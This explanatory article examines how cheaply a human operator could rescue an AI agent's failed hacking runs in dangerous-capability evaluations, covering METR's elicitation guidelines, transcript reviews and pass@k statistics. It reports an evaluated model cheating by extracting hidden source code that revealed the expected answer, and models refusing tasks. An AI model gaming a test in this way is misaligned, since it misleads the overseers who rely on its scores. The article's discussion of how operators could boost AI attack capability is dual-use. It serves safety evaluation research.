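# How cheaply a human operator could rescue an AI agent's failed attack attempts

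## What a failed run does and does not show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network. Many of these evaluations run the model as an agent, which means it uses tools in a loop where it acts, sees the result and acts again. The agent usually works alone, and the evaluators score whether it finishes the task. But a real attacker could watch the run, correct a mistake and let the agent continue, in which case a failed test would understate the danger.

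The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed records of agents attempting hacking exercises for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. In some runs, the agent made a first attempt, then stopped and asked the user for help. There was no user, so the software around the model sent a stock reply telling it to carry on and use its best judgement. These runs ended in failure, but someone using the same agent for a real attack could have answered its request.

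AISI could not tell from the records whether the answer would have been enough. The habit had almost vanished in the newest models it looked at, which date from the first half of 2025, but other ways of failing have lasted longer. The case still raises a question that anyone reading a failed score has to face, which is how little effort a person would have needed to turn that failure into a success. Such a small intervention is called a rescue, and the operator is the person who directs the agent and makes the rescue.

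### How an evaluation works

A score measures the whole setup, of which the model is one part. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model and scaffold from the benchmark, which is the set of tasks with their solutions, and from the harness, which hosts the run and handles the grading. The setup also includes a budget, which limits the steps, time or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) the agent may use.

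In AISI's review, nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs. Each agent had an isolated Linux machine and five tools, including a command line and a tool for submitting answers. A run ended when the agent submitted the right answer, when the record of the run grew too long for the model to take in at once, or when the agent had used 2.5 million tokens. AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded.

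The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the agent has to recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Grading is easy because the string either matches or doesn't, but each challenge tests a narrow skill in isolation.

A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion. It is a simulated network in which the agent has to get from one machine to the next. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total, some with simulated defences, and allowed 500 steps and two hours per run. A separate program checked the target machines for evidence that the agent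 had taken them over, rather than relying on the agent's own account.

### Why one early error can sink a long run

Later steps in a range depend on earlier ones, so an agent that never finds the password for the second machine never gets to try the third.

Suppose a task has 32 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ends the run. The agent then finishes with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%. If an operator can repair one failed step per run, the agent finishes whenever it fails at most one step, which happens with probability 0.95^32 + 32 × 0.05 × 0.95^31, or about 52%. With two repairs, the probability is about 79%.

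Real runs don't follow this closely. An agent can often go back and retry a step, which raises the first figure. Steps also differ in difficulty, and runs tend to fail at the hard ones, where a repair is least likely to be easy.

How well agents recover by themselves therefore matters, and the evidence from models up to early 2026 mostly suggests that they recover poorly. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) had panels of five language models read the complete logs of attack runs in two simulated scenarios. In the scenario that proved harder, agents were given an expert's list of ten subtasks, and none reached the last three. The judges found no meaningful adaptation after failure in any of their 20 judgements on the four main models. A typical agent changed its tool or the wording of a command but kept the assumption that had already failed. *Frontier AI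 Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports similar behaviour on CTFs, where agents tended either to succeed at the first try or to fail to debug and change course. In the other scenario of the first study, however, one run of Claude Opus 4.5 dropped an approach that wasn't working, picked another and finished. That study also looked only at the best run of each configuration, no human checked the judges' verdicts, and stronger models have appeared since.

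AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", gives the clearest case of an early obstacle leaving a later skill untested. The range is about attacking industrial control equipment. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model failed to complete it, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. A newer checkpoint of the same model then completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

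Pass-or-fail results don't distinguish such runs from hopeless ones. On "The Last Ones", the earlier checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway. An all-or-nothing score would record each of those seven as zero. Kirgis and colleagues call this "hidden progress". The usual remedy is to give partial credit for intermediate milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, and *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) computes a progress rate, the share of a task's milestones that the agent reached.

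Partial credit is better than none, but it measures how many steps a run completed, not how much effort the next step would take. A run that stopped at step 18 may have needed one missing file, or it may have had fourteen hard steps left.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations set lower bounds on what a model can do. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure is weak evidence of inability, because more training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might produce a success. They add that for misuse, evaluators only need to consider what humans can get out of the model. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of inability if evaluators have tried harder and more skilfully than any likely attacker would.

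### Four quantities under one name

People speak of what a model "can do" and may mean any of these:

1. What the agent does alone, with the scaffold and budget that the evaluators happened to choose. This is the usual headline score.
2. What the agent does with better software or a bigger budget, still with nobody helping.
3. What the agent does with an operator's help during the run.
4. What a person gains from having the model, compared with the same sort of person without it. The usual term is human uplift.

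Better software and an operator's help are easy to confuse, since both can turn the same failure into a success. But once someone has written a better scaffold, the software around the model, every later run can use it without further work, whereas an operator has to help each time. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports how agents and ten professionals did at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. GPT-5 outscored five of the professionals when it used the scaffold that the researchers had built, two when it used OpenAI's Codex, and none when it used an older research scaffold. No person steered any of these runs.

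An operator's help is also different from uplift, which is how much the agent helps the operator. On the 33 tasks of AutoPenBench, an agent working alone solved 21% and an agent with human assistance solved 64%. The gap suggests that assistance helped the agent a lot, although the two agents also differed in design, and the models are from 2024. Measuring uplift would also require the score of the same people working without the agent.

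Uplift studies make that comparison, mostly in biology. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites one in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 participants did physical laboratory work, which found no significant effect on finishing a multistage task. Both studies measured how much a model helps people, which nobody can derive from an agent's score, or vice versa.

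Evaluators often deliberately exclude an operator's help. Lin and colleagues left semi-autonomous systems out of their comparison. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which analyses entries to a competition for autonomous agents, treats runs in which users supplied key steps as invalid for its purposes, even if they produced the right flag, because it was unclear which steps the agent had found. Excluding such runs is sensible for measuring autonomy, but it removes the runs of most interest for judging misuse. CSIS lists the remaining human interventions among the things a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure.

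### What a rescue costs

The fix itself may be the smallest part of the operator's work, because the operator first has to watch the run, notice that it is going wrong and figure out why.

Watching a run takes as long as the run itself, unless the operator checks in only occasionally and accepts that the agent will waste some of its budget between checks. In AgentCyberRange, the strongest system took an average of 28 minutes for a web task and 85 minutes for an attack inside a network. Lin and colleagues ran their own agents for 16 hours, and a team member watched throughout to stop them if anything went wrong, but not to help them. An operator also has to watch runs that turn out to need no help or to be beyond saving. If one run in ten is worth rescuing, the time needed for that rescue includes the time spent watching the other nine.

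An operator can easily notice when an agent asks for help or repeats the same command. But most of AISI's transcripts were between 100 and 800 messages long, and the short ones tended to be successes. An agent's false belief is much harder to spot than a stalled run. Lohrasbi and colleagues found that the checking component of their system accepted the mere creation of a file as proof that a step had worked, so an operator who relied on it would have thought the run was going well. Software can do some of the reading. AISI paid about £30, or some 33 pence per transcript, to have another model search 90 failed transcripts for one kind of statement. But the model was searching for simple statements after the runs had ended, which is very different from diagnosing a problem during a run.

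Diagnosing the failure may take the most effort. At least four of the five judges agreed on the primary cause in only 12 of the 23 runs in Lohrasbi and colleagues' main comparison, even though the judges had the full log. Human experts might agree more often, but the study didn't test that.

The fix for a failed run can be trivial once somebody knows what it is. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), the agent recognised every challenge of one type but failed them all because its machine had no web browser. In what *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) calls "pair hacking", a little guidance from developers got an agent past a similar obstacle.

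The skill needed to rescue a failed run varies just as much. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a class of superficial failures that attentive people can detect and correct without expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task, such as an agent waiting for an approval that will never come. An agent that misunderstands a difficult technical concept needs an expert. METR presented this scheme as informed guesswork and had not tested it, but it is still useful to ask whether a careful amateur could have carried out any claimed rescue.

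### Whether the operator knows the answer

A helper who already knows the solution sees at once when the agent goes wrong and knows what to say to correct it, so noticing and diagnosing the error take almost no effort. On an unfamiliar network, even an expert has to work at both, and may send the agent the wrong way.

One failure in AgentCyberRange shows how much a rescue can depend on what the operator knows. Agents broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly, so they missed the credentials for the next system and the whole attack path beyond it. Someone who had built the range could have rescued them with one short sentence. An experienced tester who didn't know the solution might well have given the same advice out of habit, and Liu and colleagues contrast the agents with experienced testers on this point. A novice probably wouldn't have noticed the mistake.

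Much of the published evidence comes from helpers who knew. The expert who wrote the subtasks for Lohrasbi and colleagues had first solved both scenarios by hand. The hints in AgentCyberRange name the vulnerable pages or the specific weaknesses, which its designers knew because they had assembled the tasks. Such results show what the agent can do once the right information arrives. They leave open what it would cost an attacker to find that information, and against a new target the attacker usually has to find it. (Where the weakness is already public, an attacker starts with part of the answer, and the gap narrows.)

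### The missing unit

No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to report rescue effort in a standard unit, such as minutes of operator time per run saved. The nearest figure comes from ordinary programming. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers examined 15 pieces of work by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none usable as they stood. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one. For the four that had passed the automatic tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken human maintainers on average.

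Those estimates don't apply to attacks. The reviewers made them by comparing the agent's work with the known solution, did not time anyone, and called the results very rough. Much of the repair consisted of documentation, tests and tidying, which an attacker could skip. The reviewers also estimated the time needed to repair finished work, not to intervene in a live run, so their figures leave out time spent watching the agent. To get a comparable figure for attacks, evaluators would have to time operators who had not seen the solution and include the hours they spent on runs they failed to save.

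## Deciding whether a failure was superficial

How much help a failed run needed depends on why it failed, which a score doesn't record. In March 2024 METR published guidelines on elicitation, the work evaluators do to get a model to perform as well as it can. They explain how to sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

METR wanted scores to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement, because a thief might retrain a stolen model and users of a public one will try many approaches. Making every possible improvement before each evaluation would take too many resources. METR therefore proposed that evaluators start with basic improvements, including some training in following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available. They would then look at the remaining failures and correct only those that are easy to fix. Evaluators practise on development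 tasks and keep separate test tasks for the final score.

### Three kinds of failure

A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, such as a little training data, a small change to the scaffold or a bug fix. Spurious failures can change a score a great deal, but they don't reflect the model's underlying ability. Bugs always count, such as when the test machine crashes, the grading program rejects a correct answer, or a run stops early because someone set the wrong time limit. Some of the model's habits count too, such as refusing on ethical grounds or submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. So does ignorance of a few general facts, like today's date or how the tools work, because one passage added to every prompt would supply them.

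A real failure has no obvious fix, and nobody knows whether more effort would produce one. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or forget what it was trying to do. METR also counts a failure as real when the cause lies outside the model, if better software would prevent it but would take a lot of labour to find or build.

When a failure comes from a tradeoff, it is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may hurt the agent on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step for mistakes may run out of budget before it finishes. If the evaluators tell it to check less, it may finish that task and then make careless errors on the next one.

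Habits are harder to classify than bugs, and METR offers three tests for whether a habit is spurious. An attentive person without expertise should be able to spot and correct it. It should be possible to train GPT-4, a strong model at the time, to identify examples with high accuracy. And the failure should recur, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are has a bias that one instruction might correct. An agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use has no single bias to correct, so METR classes the failure as real.

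METR based the guesses behind the scheme on its experience of which failures had seemed easy to fix. It had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or that they respond to fixes as expected.

### What happens to the score

Evaluators are supposed to work on real failures using the development tasks, then leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected. They can either correct tradeoffs in the final test, or fix the most common ones during development and count the rest as failures. Two teams could therefore follow the guidelines and still report different scores for the same model.

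Spurious failures in the final test always need correcting, and METR allows three ways of doing it:

1. Count the run as a success.
2. Patch the failure and let the agent continue from that point.
3. Fix the cause and run the task again.

Some ways of scoring a superficial failure give the agent more credit than others. Suppose a bug stops the run at step 18 of the imaginary 32-step task from the previous section, where the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If someone patches the bug, the agent still has 14 steps to go, and its chance of getting them all right is 0.95^14, or about 49%. Counting the run as a success gives full credit for a task the agent would have finished only about half the time.

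Patching and continuing avoids that assumption, because the agent has to do the remaining steps. It is also the closest of the three to what an operator does in a rescue, except that METR's evaluators are allowed to patch only failures that fit the scheme, whereas an operator can try to fix any failure.

Rerunning the task is the cleanest method, but it requires a whole new run, and the result depends partly on luck. METR warns in a companion protocol for running evaluations that success can vary a lot between runs of the same agent with the same prompt, so one success after a fix is weak evidence that the fix was responsible.

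Rerunning every task after a fix is a better test than patching individual failures, partly because it also shows whether the fix harmed tasks the agent used to pass. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, found that agents failed to ask for clarification about 10% of the time. It then changed the scaffold so that an agent working on part of a task could put questions to the agent directing it, and repeated the whole benchmark. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, went from completing 59% of tasks to 66%.

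### A broken import, an early surrender and a lost detail

Agents write many short programs, which usually begin by importing libraries (collections of ready-made code). If an import fails because the evaluators forgot to install the library, or because it is no longer available online, the cause is a bug and the failure is spurious. An import can also fail because the agent made up a library that doesn't exist. If the agent keeps inventing the same one, that is a specific bad habit, which METR also calls spurious. There is much less reason to expect a simple fix to work if it invents a different one each time. If the evaluators left the library out on purpose, working without it is part of the task. METR counts restrictions on the agent's machine as a bug only when they are tighter than the evaluators intended.

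Giving up on the whole task with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure, since an instruction to keep going is harmless on nearly any task. When an agent abandons one approach too early, correcting it involves a tradeoff, because agents also pursue hopeless approaches for too long and pushing them to persist would make that worse.

The agent's own explanation isn't enough to show whether a failure was superficial. In one of the transcripts that UK AISI reviewed, a model said at length that it could not go on because it had no access to the program files it was supposed to analyse. The task had a bug if the files were missing, but if they were there and the model had failed to find them, the failure might be a bad habit or a real limit. Somebody would have to check the machine to know whether the files were there.

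When an agent gave up, AISI's scaffold already encouraged it with a stock reply telling the model to carry on. That is about the least help an operator could give, and it wasn't enough in these failed runs. An operator would have had to offer something more specific.

A dropped detail can belong to any of the three categories. For example, the task description might give a machine's address, and 200 messages later the agent might be using the wrong address.

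- A fault in the scaffold may have cut off the end of the task description, so that the model never saw the address. This is a bug.
- The record of the run may have grown too long for the model to take in at once, so the scaffold had the model write a summary to work from, and the summary left the address out. METR calls this a tradeoff, because longer summaries use up the space that they are meant to save.
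- The address may still have been in front of the model, which failed to use it. METR calls this a real failure.

In all three cases, an operator who noticed the wrong address could restate the right one with the same effort, but how often they would have to do this differs. Repairing the scaffold permanently solves the first problem, but a model that struggles to use earlier information will probably lose other details later in the run.

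### When somebody is there to help

METR's categories fit an agent that works alone, which seems to be what METR had in mind. Its companion protocol is about systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish "without humans being the bottleneck", and it explicitly excludes the risks from models that can't do substantial computer work by themselves. The guidelines also list asking a human for clarification as a spurious failure, because the agent is trying to use something that isn't available, but a human attacker at the keyboard could provide that clarification.

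A "real" failure may therefore be very easy to rescue, though METR doesn't draw this conclusion itself. The clearest case is when an agent fails because it lacks a fact that matters only to one task. METR classes this failure as real because no single passage added to every prompt could make up for it. But an operator who knows the fact can supply it in one sentence, much as a short instruction could have rescued the AgentCyberRange agents that didn't search the company wiki properly.

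Conversely, a failure may be spurious under METR's scheme because a small amount of further training would remove it, even though someone who can only use the model through a company's website can't retrain it. Refusals are the most important example. METR treats them as spurious because they don't reflect what the model is able to do. But refusals are also safeguards, and whether a particular attacker can get past one depends on how well it holds, which the scheme doesn't measure.

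METR labels a failure "spurious" or "real" according to whether evaluators could remove the problem from all runs at once, so the label alone doesn't show how much effort a rescue would take. To estimate that effort, a reader also needs to know what was missing from the particular run, and whether an operator without the solution could have worked that out.

### What reviewers found in the transcripts

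Few published transcript reviews cover hacking, and UK AISI's is the largest of those discussed here. UK AISI read failed transcripts from ten tasks, then used software to search for the problems it had noticed. The worst problem was that one of the nine models, anonymised as B4, refused in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of an apology and a refusal, usually typed into the tool for submitting answers. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate counts these runs as failed attacks, although the model never attempted an attack.

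B5, a newer model from the same developer, refused less often. A stock refusal appeared in 10% of its transcripts, and a warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31%. It still solved 55% of the tasks at least once, so the results show much of its ability, though it might have solved more without the refusals.

AISI also found that three older models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. On ten tasks that no model solved, between 20% and 60% of these models' messages declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The tools seem to have worked, since AISI found very few commands that the software couldn't interpret. AISI thought different prompts might have increased tool use, but it didn't test this. It couldn't say whether fixing the refusals and low tool use would have led the models to solve more tasks, though it thought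 B4 might have scored much higher.

Faults in the tasks and the surrounding software seem to be common in other fields. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks covering web research, scientific programming and reproducing research papers' results. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one barrier, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or an unavailable import.

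That figure doesn't mean that barriers caused 40% of the failures, because agents often recover from trouble. On two of the three benchmarks, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, including the runs that succeeded. Agents that corrected an error partway through were also 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. Someone would have to remove the barriers and rerun the tasks to find out how many failures they caused. None of the tasks involved cybersecurity.

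Kapoor and colleagues also found that on two of the benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. The evaluators' own software sometimes contributed to these violations. One benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to write something and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as the answer.

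The names researchers give to failures can also mislead. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks involving calendars, notes and email, reports "tool failure" in 95.4% of failed runs. The label covers runs in which the agent left out a change it should have made, made only part of it, or made it in the wrong place, but a reader might take it to mean that the software broke.

The same benchmark shows that fixing a superficial error, even a common one, may not be enough to rescue a run. Of the failed runs, 75.0% had a formatting error, such as a missing field or a wrong file name, and METR would call many of these spurious. But 69.7% had errors such as trusting the wrong source or mixing up records. The two percentages add up to 144.7%, so at least 44.7% of the failed runs had both kinds of error. Correcting the format would have left those runs with a second, harder problem.

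*Aegis* (2025) avoids this overlap by labelling only the first subtask that went wrong in each of 142 failed runs, ignoring errors that the agent corrected itself. This is more useful for studying rescue, because an operator who fixed the first mistake might not have to fix anything else. But the only way to find out whether the agent would then have completed the task is to make the repair and let the run continue.

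A few faulty tasks can change a headline result considerably. In late 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by estimating its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Reviewers read many failed runs and found that some tasks required tools the agent didn't have or had ambiguous instructions. When METR dropped 7 of these tasks, out of about 170 in total, the time horizon rose about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change was well within the margin of error (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and did not affect METR's conclusion about risk.

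None of these reviewers measured the share of failed attack runs that a small correction would have turned into successes. Their figures justify some suspicion of any failing score reported without a transcript review, but not raising that score by a fixed percentage.

### Whether patching inflates the score

One objection is that evaluators who look for excuses will find them, since almost any failed run can look like a near miss to someone who knows the solution. A team that reviews only failures will also correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose the grading wrongly fails five runs in every hundred and wrongly passes another five, so the errors cancel out and the overall score is right. A reviewer who reads only the failed runs will change the first five to passes but never see the other five, which makes the score five points too high.

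METR accepts this, and called its own removal of the seven tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. On its page introducing the 2024 guidelines, METR says they may give an overestimate if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. They can also give an underestimate if evaluators make the opposite mistake, or if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a specific failure that someone could correct.

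The main protection against inflated scores is the definition itself, which requires a fix to work across nearly all tasks. Evaluators therefore can't rescue a run by supplying its particular answer, and real failures still count as failures however close the agent came. Evaluators do most of their tuning on the development tasks, and if the agent scores much higher there than on the test tasks, they have probably overfitted it to the development tasks. METR also suggests putting an older, familiar model through the same procedure to check whether its score is about what people would expect. If the older model looks far more capable than anyone has found it to be in use, the corrections have probably been too generous.

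Most of METR's other safeguards are meant to prevent scores that are too low. An outside reviewer should be able to confirm that every run counted as a failure has a written explanation that justifies leaving it as one. Evaluators must not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team should then try to find one. If evaluators suspect that a success is undeserved, they may change the task and repeat it only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task is much easier than they had thought.

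This imbalance makes sense for a safety test. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low score, so METR worried most about people explaining successes away. But the imbalance also makes a corrected score better suited to ruling out danger than to estimating what the agent typically does. METR warns that finding and correcting failures may also take a great deal of labour. To make the transcripts easier to review, UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

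Successes need the same scrutiny, and newer models have made this more urgent. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating runs as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours with an enormous margin of error. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement.

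Results for humans depend on similar choices. In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) says it excludes failed human attempts when estimating how long a task takes, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting them as evidence that the tasks were longer would have raised the estimates.

Readers can check for inflation most easily when a report gives the score before and after corrections, the number of runs changed, and how each was changed. It also helps if the evaluators applied the same corrections to another model. When METR removed the seven faulty tasks, the time horizon of the older GPT-5 also rose by about 28%, so the faults had lowered both models' results without making the newer one look worse by comparison.

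## Counting repeated attempts

An operator's simplest response to a failed run is to start it again, which takes no diagnosis and almost no skill. Readers of a reported failure therefore need to know how many attempts the agent had. Evaluators usually report repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

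pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty.

Evaluators don't know p, so they run the agent n times, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k for any k up to n:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose one of ten runs succeeded and we want pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs, 126 leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 50%.

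Using the observed rate of 10% as p in the first formula would give 41%. This method gives too low a result on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The estimator is right on average if the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

Any single estimate can still be far off. With ten runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 0% after no successes, 50% after one and 78% after two, so one lucky run changes the estimate a lot. Ten failures out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%, and an agent with that rate would succeed at least once in five attempts about 78% of the time. Six successes in ten runs give an estimate of 100%, because only four runs failed and any five must include a success, but ten runs are too few to establish that the agent would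 always succeed within five attempts.

UK AISI's transcript review gave agents ten attempts at each task, so failing a task there is stronger evidence that an agent can't do it than failing a task it tried only once.

### When the formula misleads

Because tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to an agent's average score overestimates what retrying can do. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks in a test at its first attempt. If it has a 50% chance on every task, five attempts will solve about 97% of them. But if it always solves the easy half and never solves the hard half, five attempts will still solve only 50%. Evaluators can avoid the overestimate by estimating pass@k for each task and then averaging the results.

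Failures on a single target can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a network has a weakness the agent can find, and each attempt has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. A single attempt then succeeds 10% of the time, so the formula gives a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The actual chance is about 19%, and it cannot exceed 20% however many attempts the agent makes.

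Another problem with retries within one run is that models repeat themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes an experiment that let models submit up to 999 answers per run, but stopped a run after three equivalent answers in a row. On three of the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way. Telling such an agent to try again will achieve little. Pointing out its mistaken assumption might achieve much more, but the operator would first have to work out what that assumption is.

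Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy in a CTF, and an intruder can usually tell whether a login worked. But a novice with ten candidate laboratory protocols may not know which is sound, and pass@k would count the set as a success if any one of them was.

In the same experiment, resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain depends on counting a run as solved if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small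 pilot, another language model recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best answer, so that choice doesn't always require a human expert.

### One long run or ten short ones

Ten attempts use more tokens than one, unless each gets a smaller budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* therefore also compares one long run with up to ten shorter runs that use the same number of tokens in total.

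On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the token budget across ten runs raised average success from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks are more like hacking, the gain was smaller, from 66% to 72%. There, ten short runs did better than one long run only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, because with less than that each run was too short to make progress.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one. This comparison covered only six models and none of the cyber tests, but it suggests that an operator with a recent model may do better to let a run continue than to restart it. The term pass@10 can also mean ten attempts with a full budget each in one report and ten attempts with a tenth of the budget each in another.

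### Starting over or retrying one step

Restarting a task discards the agent's progress. If a task has four steps and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each, it completes all four with probability 0.5^4, or 6.25%. A second full attempt raises the chance of at least one completion to about 12%.

If the agent keeps its progress and gets one independent retry at each step, its chance of passing a given step rises to 75%, and its chance of completing the task rises to 0.75^4, or about 32%. Reaching the same figure by restarting would take six full attempts. Counting every try at every step, retrying single steps takes about 4 tries on average, compared with nearly 10 for restarting.

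An operator can get this benefit by saving the agent's progress and returning the agent to the step that failed. This takes little more effort than starting over, if someone can tell which step failed and the earlier work is still usable. Earlier work often remains usable in a real intrusion, since a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) showed in October that the difference is far larger when successes are rare. They consider a task with k milestones in a fixed order (k now counts milestones, not attempts). The agent makes B attempts in total. Each attempt is one try at one milestone and succeeds with a small probability p.

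- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task is roughly Bp^k. The agent needs k successes in a row, which has probability p^k, and there are about B points at which such a streak could start.
- If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)^k/k!. The k successes can now fall anywhere among the B attempts, and there are about B^k/k! ways to place them.

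Both approximations require the probabilities to be small, and the second also requires Bp to be small.

If an attack has four milestones and the agent has a 0.1% chance of passing each one, 100 attempts with a full reset give it about a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing the attack. If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, the chance is about 4 in a million, some 40,000 times higher. A single checkpoint halfway gives about 5 in a billion. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under a full reset, but multiplies it by about 16 when the agent keeps its progress.

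### What ten failures at each step can rule out

Dangerous-capability evaluations often produce what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a clean sheet, a record with no successes. They reanalysed one that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two early Gemini models tried a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Each model started from a prepared state at each milestone and failed all ten attempts at every milestone.

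Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answer is 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, and 10 if it keeps its progress.

The arithmetic is simplest if the success rate is the same at every milestone. If that rate were above about 8.8%, forty failures in a row would have a probability below 2.5%, so 8.8% is the highest rate consistent with the record at that threshold. At 8.8%, four successes in a row have a probability of about 0.006%, which adds up to 1% over about 166 possible starting points. The first three attempts can't complete a streak of four, so by this simple bound the chance of a streak stays within about 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends that to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure,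 it needs four successes in total, not four in a row. The chance of that is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

Each of these attempts is at a single milestone, so ten of them amount to very little activity. The same record covers 166 whole runs, each started from scratch.

Testing for longer campaigns soon becomes impractical if the agent can keep its progress. To show that the risk over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 recorded failures under a full reset, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

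All these figures depend on strict assumptions. The agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcut or alternative route, and every attempt must count towards the total. The evaluators must fix the number of tests in advance. The most demanding assumption is that, whatever has happened so far, the next attempt is no more likely to succeed than the test attempts at that milestone were.

The last condition determines which kinds of human help the result covers. If an operator only orders a retry, the chance of success at that milestone may stay the same, and the figure of ten attempts still applies. But if the operator supplies a missing fact, as the hints in AgentCyberRange do, the chance may rise above the tested rate, and then the record provides no guarantee. The condition also fails if the agent learns from its failures, or if the prepared states are harder to work from than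 the ones it reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier evidence that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents finish whole tasks.

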